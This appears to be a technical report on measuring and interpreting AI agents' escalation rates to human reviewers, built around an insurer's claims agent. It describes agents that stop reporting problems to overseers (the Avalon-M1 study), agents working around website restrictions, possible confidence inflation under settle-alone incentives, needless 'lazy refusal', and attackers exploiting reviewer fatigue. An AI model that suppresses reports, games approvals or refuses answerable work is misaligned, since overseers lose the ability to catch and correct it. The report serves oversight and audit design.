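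The researchers designed the training questions so that answering all of them would lose points, and other projects have rewarded abstention without a collapse. Where collapse is a risk, they recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. The operator applies a confidence threshold only after deployment. This would also make the escalation rate easier to interpret, because the threshold would be a logged setting instead of something the model learned in training.

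Training that avoids a collapse can still produce many needless escalations. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to abstain when they lack the information to answer. Trust-Align 3B's correct abstention rate rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Before fine-tuning, the model had correctly answered 43% of the answerable questions it now declined. If an agent behaved like this and 10% of its cases needed a human, it would escalate about 60% of all its cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent that always escalates saves no human work.

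A penalty for needless questions risks teaching an agent never to ask anything, since that avoids the penalty. Trinh and colleagues built a safeguard against this into their training reward.

### Falling reports to humans in Avalon-M1

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents can recognise a problem and stop reporting it. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, in which one copy acted as chief executive and hired up to eight others as specialists. All the copies worked against a deadline and shared one reward for the team's results. The researchers saved the model at ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200, and ran each saved version 30 times in three scenarios that tested whether agents would involve humans outside the team.

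In the takeover scenario, eight agents could revoke a human committee's control, petition the committee, or file a concern with an independent inspector-general. No agent took control in any of the 300 runs. At step 50, agents filed at least one concern in every run and petitioned the committee in 20% of runs. From step 100 on, they did either in at most 7% of runs.

In the cyberattack scenario, other agents pressed the model to join an attack on a simulated model-hosting service to get credit for a task it couldn't solve. No agent joined in, but the share of runs in which an agent told the evaluations team fell from 77% at step 50 to 20% at step 100, and to 0–3% from step 150 onward.

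In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every stage, and some also reported it to the regulator. Reporting fell by almost half and then recovered.

| Training step | Takeover: runs with a concern or petition | Cyberattack: runs with a report | Whistleblowing: engineers who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 77% | 68% |
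| 165–170 | At most 7% | 0–3% | 36–38% |
| 190 | At most 7% | 0% | 68% |
| 200 | At most 7% | 0% | 53% |

The agents' reasoning indicates that most of them still noticed the problem. In the takeover scenario, 88–98% of agents considered the override at every stage. The cyberattack scenario offers more direct evidence because the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned alerting the evaluations team. It did in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, while actual reports almost disappeared. The share then fell to 90% at steps 186–190 and 70% at step 200, so fewer agents were considering a report by the end.

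An operator who counted only harmful actions would have found none at any point. Counting reports instead might have led the operator to conclude that the agents were meeting fewer problems, although the scenarios were the same each time.

The drops in reporting in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios are much too large to be due to chance, but zero reports in 30 runs is still compatible with a true reporting rate of up to about 10%. From step 186 onward, the agents that applied the pressure in the cyberattack scenario ran on a different version of the model, though reporting had collapsed well before then.

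Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, but they say their experiments "do not isolate this cause". The deadline may also have discouraged messages that didn't advance the task. The researchers didn't train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the shared reward may not be responsible. A missing reward alone doesn't easily explain the recovery in whistleblowing, since that reward was missing throughout.

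Similar behaviour occurs outside designed scenarios. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Targets and payment per settled case

Operators can create the same pressure without retraining the agent. Suppose the insurer's managers want the agent to settle 92% of claims without a person, up from 88% now. Given the scores from the ordinary week described earlier, the team can meet that target by lowering the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.72, so that the agent settles 400 more claims itself.

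If the scores are accurate, the agent will get about 76% of those claims right and about 96 a week wrong. At $5 a review and $50 an error, the insurer saves $2,000 a week on reviews and loses $4,800 to mistakes. The savings show up immediately in the support team's budget, while the losses may show up months later in a different one.

tianpan.co's *When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue* describes a similar division, in which the AI team is responsible for the deflection rate, the support team is responsible for the queue, and nobody is responsible for the total cost of resolving a case. Salesforce's decision to raise its support agent's handoff rate shows that a company can reverse course.

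A team can also meet the target without changing the threshold. It can send difficult claims straight to staff so that those claims never enter the agent's count, much as California's disengagement reports were said to encourage companies to test cars in easier places. Or it can make the button for reaching a person harder to find. According to tianpan.co, some platforms count it as a successful deflection when a customer gets a useless answer and gives up.

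A vendor paid per settled case has a similar incentive. Suppose the insurer pays $1 for each claim that the vendor's agent settles without a person. The vendor earns $1 whether the decision is right or wrong, and nothing if the agent escalates. This rewards guessing even more than an accuracy test does, because a wrong answer on the test gets no credit.

The contract could make the vendor pay K dollars for each error the insurer discovers. If the insurer discovers a share d of all errors, the vendor profits from settling a claim when

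1 > dK(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(dK)

To make escalating a claim more profitable than settling it whenever p is below 90%, K has to be 10/d. If the insurer relies on complaints, and complaints reveal 5% of errors, the vendor must pay $200 for each error discovered. If audits reveal half of all errors, $20 is enough. If the contract only refunded the $1 fee, the vendor would earn more by settling every claim.

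The contract also needs to define when a claim is settled. If a claim counts as settled when the customer stops replying, the vendor gets paid for customers who give up. Waiting several days to see whether the customer makes contact again, through any channel, would prevent some of these payments.

### When escalation is the easy way out

Some incentives, unlike an accuracy test, push the escalation rate up. Suppose an agent loses a point for each wrong decision and scores zero for a right decision or an escalation. If p is the probability that it decides a claim correctly, deciding has an expected score of −(1 − p), so escalating never scores worse than deciding, however easy the claim is.

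tianpan.co argues that customer-support agents often face incentives like these. A wrong answer can bring a complaint, and a clarifying question may make the customer impatient, but a polite handover ends the agent's part in the conversation. If engineers retrain the agent or rewrite its prompt in response to complaints, it will gradually escalate more. The article offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible, and training experiments have produced something similar.

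In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing. When the researchers offered 0.05 points for declining, an agent trained from scratch declined 99.9% of questions. They attribute this to "lazy refusal", since declining takes much less work than a search with many steps. An agent that had first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches declined only 24%, even when declining earned 0.2 points.

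Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had unpredictable effects here, although it had worked well for Shi and colleagues. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the agent trained from scratch declined 52% of the test questions, while the agent that had seen successful searches declined 2%.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by adjusting the reward for declining to each question. They estimated the agent's chance of success on the question, p, before this stage of training, and set the basic reward for declining at 1 − p^0.2. The reward was about 0.45 points for a question with a 5% chance of success and about 0.04 for one with an 80% chance. The agent then declined 19% of questions. The share of its answers that were right rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions it got right fell only from 55% to 53%.

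The method also lowered the reward when the agent declined more often than these estimates implied, and raised it when the agent declined less often. An operator who trains an agent this way partly sets its escalation rate in advance. If the incoming cases later become harder, the estimates will be out of date.

For deployed agents, tianpan.co recommends penalizing escalation and labelling every escalated case as necessary or avoidable. It counts an escalation as necessary only if the human took an action the agent wasn't allowed to take or used information the agent didn't have. That definition is too narrow for safety. A claims handler may judge conflicting evidence better than the agent even with the same file, and an agent penalized for escalating such claims will learn to decide them itself. Reviewers should instead label whether a person should have decided the case, as in the random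 audit, and the operator should count missed escalations as well as needless ones.

### Tests that separate suppression from improvement

An operator who suspects that incentives have lowered the rate can start by comparing what the agent notices with what it does. If an agent escalates only after noticing a reason to, then

recall = share of cases where it notices × share of those it escalates

Suppose the insurer runs both versions of its agent on 100 past claims that needed escalation to a person, and reviewers check whether each version's reasoning mentions the problem that called for it.

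| | Notices the problem | Escalates after noticing | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| New version, if it has stopped noticing | 37% | 94% | 35% |
| New version, if it notices but keeps the claim | 80% | 44% | 35% |

The last two rows have the same recall but need different remedies. An agent that has stopped noticing problems may need better information or training, while one that notices them and keeps the claim probably needs different incentives or a rule that forces a handover. The agent noticed the problem in 80 claims, so the standard error on the 44% is about 5.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it easily from 94%. An agent that had actually improved would keep its recall on these claims and escalate fewer of the claims that didn't need a person.

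Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what an agent has noticed. When mentions of alerting the evaluations team fell to 70% in the cyberattack scenario, agents may have thought of it less often or only written it down less often. If the operator's training penalizes expressions of doubt, the agent may learn to leave them out while making the same claims. The operator should therefore use the reasoning for measurement, not to set rewards. The same reviewers or the same model should label the reasoning from both versions.

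Another test varies the cost of errors while keeping the cases the same. The insurer could replay 500 claims three times, telling the agent that an error costs two, four or ten times as much as a review. The agent should then escalate claims when its confidence is below 50%, 75% or 90% respectively, so it should escalate more each time. Suppose the old version escalates 3%, 9% and 20% of the claims, and the new version escalates 7%, 8% and 8%. The new version has become much less responsive to the cost of errors, which an improvement in ability wouldn't explain.

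The comparison with the old version is essential because some models respond weakly to stated costs anyway, as Qwen3.5-9B did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests. If the agent's prompt mentions a target for settling claims, the insurer should also replay the claims with that mention removed. If the agent then escalated more often, that would show that the target directly affects its decisions.

The insurer should record when targets, bonuses, contracts and thresholds change and compare those dates with changes in the escalation rate, which can reveal pressure that comes from people. Suppose a target takes effect for household claims but not for motor claims, and the escalation rate then falls from 12% to 8% for household claims and to 11% for motor claims. About three points of the four-point fall in household claims coincide with the target rather than with something that affected both types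 of claim. A rate that drops near the end of each quarter and then recovers would also be suspicious.

Stored confidence scores help explain a drop in escalations. If 12% of household claims still score below 0.80 but the agent now escalates only 8%, someone has probably lowered the threshold or added a rule that overrides it. If only 8% now score below 0.80, the claims or the agent's confidence have changed. Timing is weaker evidence of the cause when a company introduces a target and a new model in the same week, so it helps to introduce them at least a few weeks apart and audit settled claims before and after each.

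Operators who train their own agents should run the same test cases on several saved versions. In Avalon-M1's whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell by almost half between steps 50 and 170 but returned to its step 50 level by step 190, so comparing only steps 50 and 190 would have missed the drop.

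## How reviewers' alert fatigue changes what the rate means

An escalation protects the insurer only if someone examines the claim. The calculations so far have counted a needed escalation as a success once it reached the review queue. But if reviewers catch only a share v of the claims that need them, the share of all such claims that get a proper human decision is

R × v

If an agent escalates 75% of problems (its escalation recall) and reviewers catch 80% of those they receive, reviewers catch 60% of all problems. The escalation log doesn't include the reviewers' catch rate, which can fall as the escalation rate rises because people pay less attention to frequent or repetitive alerts and requests. This is known as alert fatigue.

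### Overload and desensitisation

Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from medicine, where software interrupts doctors with warnings and reminders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for it. The first is cognitive overload, in which people receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss important alerts among uninformative ones. The second is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it.

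Sending reviewers fewer escalations should restore their attention fairly quickly if they are overloaded, but it may not help much if they are desensitised. In that case, the insurer may need to rotate reviewers or change how it presents the claims.

The researchers used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. In that period, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example about overdue vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

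| Prediction | Reminders | Drug warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Overload: clinicians with more patients or visits accept fewer | Not supported | Not supported |
| Overload: clinicians who get more of these alerts per visit accept fewer | Supported: 30% less likely to accept for each extra reminder | No clear effect |
| Overload: clinicians who get more repeats for the same patient accept fewer | Supported: 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the share of repeats | Similar effect, but possibly due to chance |
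| Desensitisation: acceptance falls in the months after a new alert appears | Not supported | Not tested |

The number and repetition of reminders therefore mattered more than how busy the clinician was. The results for drug warnings are weak partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings, which left little room for acceptance to fall further.

The test of desensitisation was small, with six new reminders and 46 clinicians. Only the reminder for flu vaccinations showed an early peak followed by a decline, and patients seen late in the season had probably already been vaccinated. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may still occur with some alerts.

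The study also did not check which alerts clinicians were right to dismiss. A doctor who has already declined a reminder for a good reason will probably decline it again, and may have read it carefully both times. Repeats are still a sensible place for the insurer to start reducing reviewers' load. If the agent asks three times about the same missing receipt, the questions could be combined without hiding any claim from reviewers.

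### Later findings from hospitals

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, and the doctors described both mechanisms. Some found alerts tiring because each took effort to interpret, while others had become complacent and clicked through them automatically. A mistake could make a doctor attentive again, but the old habit tended to return. Some doctors also said they could recognise a familiar alert at a glance and respond appropriately, so a quick dismissal isn't always careless.

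A few sources can produce much of the load. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of one institution's 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert accounted for nearly half of all overrides. An operator with good reason codes could look for a similar concentration among its escalations. Someone also has to be responsible for removing the worst sources. At the hospital in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an alert counted as successful if it worked as designed, whether or not anybody found it helpful, and staff changed or retired few alerts.

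Too many alerts can also lead people to turn off the whole system. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff had deliberately disabled alarms, which lowers the alert rate without making patients safer.

Long sessions don't always make people less accurate. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. As the experts read 200 consecutive cases without a 20-minute break, their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The share of cancers detected didn't fall, and the experts raised fewer false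 alarms, though a manager might take the shorter times and lower recall rate as signs of fatigue.

These experts set their own pace and chose when to take breaks, which may explain why their results were better than those from more artificial settings. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop where 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. The insurer therefore can't assume that its reviewers tire at any particular rate, or that faster reviews are worse.

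### Permission prompts

Coding agents often ask for approval before running a command. Each of these permission prompts escalates a single action, and a user may get dozens in a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. This could mean that nearly all the commands are safe. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

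Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than with their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, perhaps by working faster.

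The decline within sessions fits alert fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the problem. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have already had a habit of approving from earlier work, not understood the commands, or not seen checking as part of the job. A break after every 20 prompts would not solve any of these problems.

How often users reject a prompt also seems to depend on what it asks. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans may need changing more often, but they are also easier to judge than a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script whose effects the user can't see.

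Fewer prompts may not be enough to make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action let through about 40% of the seven. Another group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the seven, mostly by approving them when asked. The two designs differed in several ways, and even 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so reducing a much heavier load could still help.

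### Rising approval in code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed changes that agents proposed to public software projects. Each person reviewed at least ten changes, and together they completed 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's work to 36.8% in the second. Between the first tenth and the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

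The proposed changes didn't get smaller. Reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone either, since the approval rate for changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but reviewers may have trusted the agents more because their code improved. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers didn't measure code quality directly. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely, so comments wouldn't fall. This argument isn't very strong, since better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but proposals may have spent most of that time waiting for a reviewer.

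Approvals can therefore rise because the work improved or because reviewers checked it less carefully. The projects could have told which by counting the bugs that later turned up in approved code, or by having a second person review a random sample.

### When more escalations catch fewer errors

If attention falls as the load grows, there is a point beyond which further escalations make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, demonstrates this with a simulation. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C escalations and then gets worse:

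reliability after ℓ escalations = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

For example, a reviewer with a capacity C of 25 catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 escalations and 20% after 65 or more. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
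|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard escalates less often than the safest rate, it lets through too many dangerous actions itself, and when it escalates more often, the tired reviewer lets them through. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, a malicious action that came after 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. When the guard escalated 26%, no malicious action got through until about 100 harmless ones came first.

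Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The optimal rates of 64% and 72% also depend on a set of actions chosen to be difficult, so they don't show what rate would be right for an insurer. An insurer can still use the method of comparing the extra cases that reach reviewers with the loss of attention to all the others.

Suppose the insurer raises its threshold so that the escalation rate goes from 12% to 20%, but keeps the same reviewers. The catch rates below are assumptions.

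| | 12% escalated | 20% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claims escalated per week | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Claims that need a human and reach reviewers | 750 | 900 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 80% | 60% |
| Caught by reviewers | 600 | 540 |
| Approved by reviewers by mistake | 150 | 360 |
| Kept by the agent | 250 | 100 |

Escalation recall rises from 75% to 90%, so reviewers receive 900 of the claims that need them instead of 750, but they catch only 540 instead of 600. The higher escalation rate is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than 600 of the 900, or about 67%.

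Some systems account for the reviewer's condition. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained one that uses both the difficulty of a case and the number of cases the reviewer has already handled. Mou and colleagues' system instead uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions. In tests on simulated reviewers, both did better than methods that assume the reviewer's performance stays constant.

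With a system like this, the escalation rate might fall every afternoon because the reviewers are tired, even if the claims and the agent's ability are the same as in the morning. Mou and colleagues' system learns about the reviewer only from the cases it hands over, so if it stops handing cases over, it can't learn that the reviewer has recovered.

### How hurried approvals lower the rate

Fatigue can also distort the evidence that operators use to set the threshold. Suppose the insurer counts an escalation as needed if the reviewer changes the agent's proposed decision, and as needless if the reviewer approves it. Suppose also that reviewers change a decision only when they notice it is wrong. At the 20% rate, they change 540 of 2,000 escalated claims, so only 27% of escalations look needed. The true figure is 45%, because reviewers also approved 360 wrong decisions.

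A manager who sees that 73% of escalations were apparently needless will probably loosen the threshold, especially if they have a target for claims settled without staff. Whether this helps depends on why reviewers were missing things. If they were overloaded, returning to a 12% escalation rate restores their catch rate to 80%, and they catch 600 claims instead of 540. If they were desensitised, they still catch only 60% at that same escalation rate, and the number falls to 450.

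In the second case, the figures will give the manager a reason to continue. The last row uses the earlier example in which a looser threshold cut the escalation rate to 8% and recall to 57.5%.

| Escalation rate | Needed claims that reach reviewers | Caught, if reviewers still catch 60% | Escalations that look needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 540 | 27% |
| 12% | 750 | 450 | 37.5% |
| 8% | 575 | 345 | 43% |

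Each step brings fewer escalations and apparently better precision, while the number of claims that people catch falls by more than a third.

Software could create this feedback loop without a manager. Turan suggests adjusting thresholds based on what reviewers approve and reject, with a check before any change takes effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a similar risk in training in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success, an agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired people approve quickly. They present this as a possibility and give no example of a deployed agent that has learned to do it.

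Users can have the same effect by changing their own settings. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic says that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of 290 reports involved automatic approval, sometimes because users would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

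The insurer can break the loop by having someone with enough time re-examine a random sample of escalated claims without seeing the first reviewer's decision. It should use that sample to set the threshold and estimate precision and recall.

### What workers did after taking over at Alibaba

People may also put less effort into an escalation because they think it is too late to help, as the field experiment on Taobao suggests. For 17 days in August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise the agent on simple chats while handling other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent. Customers' ratings of the simple chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, while ratings of the other chats rose by 0.09, perhaps because workers could give them more attention.

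Wang and colleagues then compared the 11,069 chats that the agent had started with similar chats handled entirely by people.

| How the chat reached a worker | Share of chats | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts within a week | Messages from the worker after taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | No clear change | No clear change | 10.0 |
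| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | −0.93 | +6 points | 8.9 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | −0.52 | −3 points, possibly chance | 9.9 |
| It didn't | 35% | −0.86 | No clear change | None |

Workers largely made up for the agent's technical failures, although these chats took longer. They replied more slowly to frustrated customers, asked them for less information and offered them fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats because the software usually passed them on late. Workers who used their own judgement usually stepped in earlier and put in about as much effort as they did on technical problems.

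The random assignment supports the overall effects on ratings, but the types of handover weren't randomly assigned. A customer who is already angry will tend to give a low rating whoever takes over, and the comparison chats probably included many customers who never became angry. The reduction in effort is also only about one message per chat.

Still, the same escalation rate can be worth much less if handovers come later. If an operator tells its agent to make two more attempts before calling a person, some customers will get their answer and the rate will fall. But those who do reach a person will be more frustrated, and the worker may try less hard to help them. The operator could detect this delay by recording what triggered each handover and how many messages came before it.

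### What to record beside the rate

Four measures help to show whether escalations still get a proper review.

| Measure | What fatigue would do | What else could cause the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent actively reviewing each case | Reduce it, especially late in a shift | Practice, or easier cases |
| Reversals, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers change | Reduce it | A better agent, or more needless escalations |
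| Backlog and waiting time | Increase them, if tired reviewers work more slowly | Staff absences, or a sudden rise in cases |
| Share of seeded errors that reviewers catch | Reduce it | Harder seeds |

Review time and backlog are best read together. If a careful review takes six minutes, 1,200 claims a week need 120 hours of work. When the rate rises to 20% and the staff stays the same, either the average review shrinks to 3.6 minutes or the backlog grows by 800 claims a week. In the first case, an operator who saw only a short queue might think the team was coping. Waiting time should be measured separately from review time, since it was unclear in the code-review study which had grown.

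Reversals are ambiguous for the same reason as approvals. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly says that overriding a hospital alert doesn't necessarily mean fatigue or unsafe care. It recommends recording why people override alerts and what happens to patients afterwards.

The most direct way to test the reviewers, rather than the agent, is for the operator to put deliberately wrong proposals straight into the review queue. With 50 of these seeded errors, reviewers who catch 80% would find about 40, and those who catch 60% would find about 30. An operator who treated 36 or more as a good result would misjudge either group about 6% of the time. Spreading the seeded errors across the shift, and repeating the test after a week with fewer escalations, would help show whether reviewers are overloaded or desensitised.

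Mitchell and colleagues recommend several of these measures but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse them to judge individual performance. People also adapt to whatever their managers measure. For example, a reviewer with a three-minute minimum can leave a claim open for three minutes without reading it. The insurer would therefore do better to use the results to adjust workloads and breaks than to rank its staff.

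## Deciding what a shift means and how to respond

Reviewers' reversals are the last of six measurements that help explain a change in the escalation rate. AWS warns in its guidance that operators will fix the wrong thing if they confuse a change in the inputs, a change in the right answers and a decline in the agent's work.

The table shows what each main explanation should do to the six measurements, compared with the period before the change.

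| Explanation | Escalation rate | Case mix | Replay | Escalation precision | Missed escalations in the audit | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | Falls | Easier types | No difference | Falls | Fewer | Fall |
| Harder cases (A) | Rises | Harder types | No difference | Rises | More | Rise |
| Unfamiliar cases (A) | Often rises, but may stay flat or fall | New types, or changes within types | No difference | Either way | Usually more | Either way |
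| Better agent | Falls | Steady | Shows the fall | Rises | No more than before | Usually rise |
| Overconfidence (B) | Falls | Steady | Shows the fall | Either way | More | Either way |
| Suppressed escalation (B) | Falls | Steady | Shows the fall | Either way | More | Either way |
| Underconfidence, or a reward for escalating | Rises | Steady | Shows the rise | Falls | No more than before | Fall |
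| Reviewer feedback (hurried approvals lead someone to loosen the threshold) | Falls in steps | Steady | Shows the fall only with the new threshold | Rises | More | Fall before the rate does |
| Rule change | Either way, on one date | Steady | Shows the change only with the new rule | Either way | More if the rule is looser | Either way |
| Logging change | Either way, on one date | Steady | No difference | No real change | No real change | No real change |

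Rows with the same letter can produce the same results in every column. To tell the A rows apart, reviewers can check whether a given confidence score still corresponds to the same accuracy. The B rows are harder to tell apart, as the claims agent example will show. Precision doesn't help because it depends on which escalations disappear. In the earlier examples, where the escalation rate fell from 12% to 8%, precision dropped to 44% when the agent lost only needed escalations and rose to 72% when it escalated less of everything.

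Real changes often combine several rows, so it is worth filling in the table separately for each large type of case.

### The claims agent's fall from 12% to 8%

The insurer installs a new model on a Monday, and escalations fall from 1,200 a week to 800. Chance would normally keep the rate between about 11% and 13%, so something has changed. The reviewers' queue also received 400 fewer claims, which rules out a change in how the agent logs escalations. The threshold is still 0.80 and the spending limits are the same, so neither a rule change nor feedback from reviewers caused the drop.

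The mix of claim types is steady too, but claims could have become easier within each type. The insurer therefore replays 1,000 claims that arrived after the update.

| | New version escalates | New version handles alone |
|---|---|---|
| Old version escalates | 65 | 55 |
| Old version handles alone | 15 | 865 |

The old version escalates 12% of these claims and the new one 8%. The difference is nearly five times its standard error, and both versions processed the same claims, so the cause must be in the new version, though the lower rate could still be an improvement.

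The audit makes it very unlikely that the agent only stopped making needless escalations. Reviewers check 300 of the claims that the new version settled and find 21 missed escalations, which implies about 640 a week. If only needless escalations had stopped, they would have found about eight in the sample, and precision would have been 94% instead of the 44% they found. As in the earlier calculation, recall has fallen from 75% to about 35%.

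Reviewers also read the 70 claims that only one of the two versions escalated. Of the 55 that only the old version escalated, 42 needed a person, and the new version decided 17 of those 42 wrongly. Of the 15 that only the new version escalated, two needed a person. Reading these claims is quick and shows what kinds the new version has stopped escalating. It can't replace the audit, though, because it leaves out claims that needed a person but that neither version escalated.

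The remaining explanations are overconfidence and suppressed escalation. The stored confidence scores are easy to check first. Only 8% of claims now score below 0.80, so the scores have risen. This points towards overconfidence, but training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks alone can also teach it to report high scores.

The next test, described earlier, is whether the agent's reasoning mentions the problem in claims that needed a person. If the new version mentions the problem but doesn't escalate the claim, it may have learned to finish regardless, or it may overestimate how well it can handle the problem.

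To test whether incentives or overconfidence is the more likely cause, the insurer can give the 42 claims to a fresh copy of the new model that doesn't have to settle them, and ask how likely each decision is to be right. Suppose the agent's average confidence score on these claims was 0.88, but it was right on only 25 of them, or 60%. If the fresh copy's average estimate is near 0.60, that would suggest the model can recognise the doubtful claims but reports more confidence when it has to settle them, which makes incentives more likely. An average near 0.88 would fit overconfidence, but less conclusively, because training could have raised both scores. The insurer could also replay the claims with different stated costs for errors as a second check.

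### Acting before the cause is known

The insurer can decide what to do this week without knowing which explanation is right. The new version fails to escalate about 400 more claims a week that need a person. If it gets 40% of them wrong, as it did in the replay, the roughly 160 errors would cost $8,000 at $50 each. Returning to the old version would add 400 reviews at $5 each, or $2,000, so rolling back is the better choice even if reviewers miss some of the errors.

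How quickly to act depends on the possible harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors that determine how strong an agent's controls should be: the stakes, how easily someone can reverse an action, and what the agent's tools and memory let it do. It lists financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible, and a claims agent produces both. An agent that schedules meetings has lower stakes, so its operator could reasonably leave it running for another week while auditing a larger sample.

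The insurer can also make the agent's decisions easier to reverse, for example by holding payments for two days. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers have the authority to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access to tools and roll back actions that haven't yet taken effect. Without that authority, reviewers can approve claims but can't intervene when a problem affects hundreds of them.

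Rolling back doesn't correct the claims the new version has already settled. Checking all 9,200 claims it settled each week would take too long, but the insurer can run the old version on them and review the ones it would have escalated. Based on the replay, reviewers would check about 550 claims a week and find 420 that needed a person, roughly two-thirds of the missed escalations.

### Choosing a longer-term response

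| Response | What speaks for it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back the agent | The new version does worse on the same cases | The provider may have withdrawn the old version, which may also lack other improvements |
| Restore the old threshold | Someone loosened it to meet a target or because reviewers approved nearly everything | It does nothing if the threshold never moved |
| Require review for some case types | It works even if the agent's confidence or incentives are wrong | It uses reviewers' time and leaves other types unprotected |
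| Add audits | The cause or the size of the problem is uncertain | Audits prevent harm only if someone acts on them |
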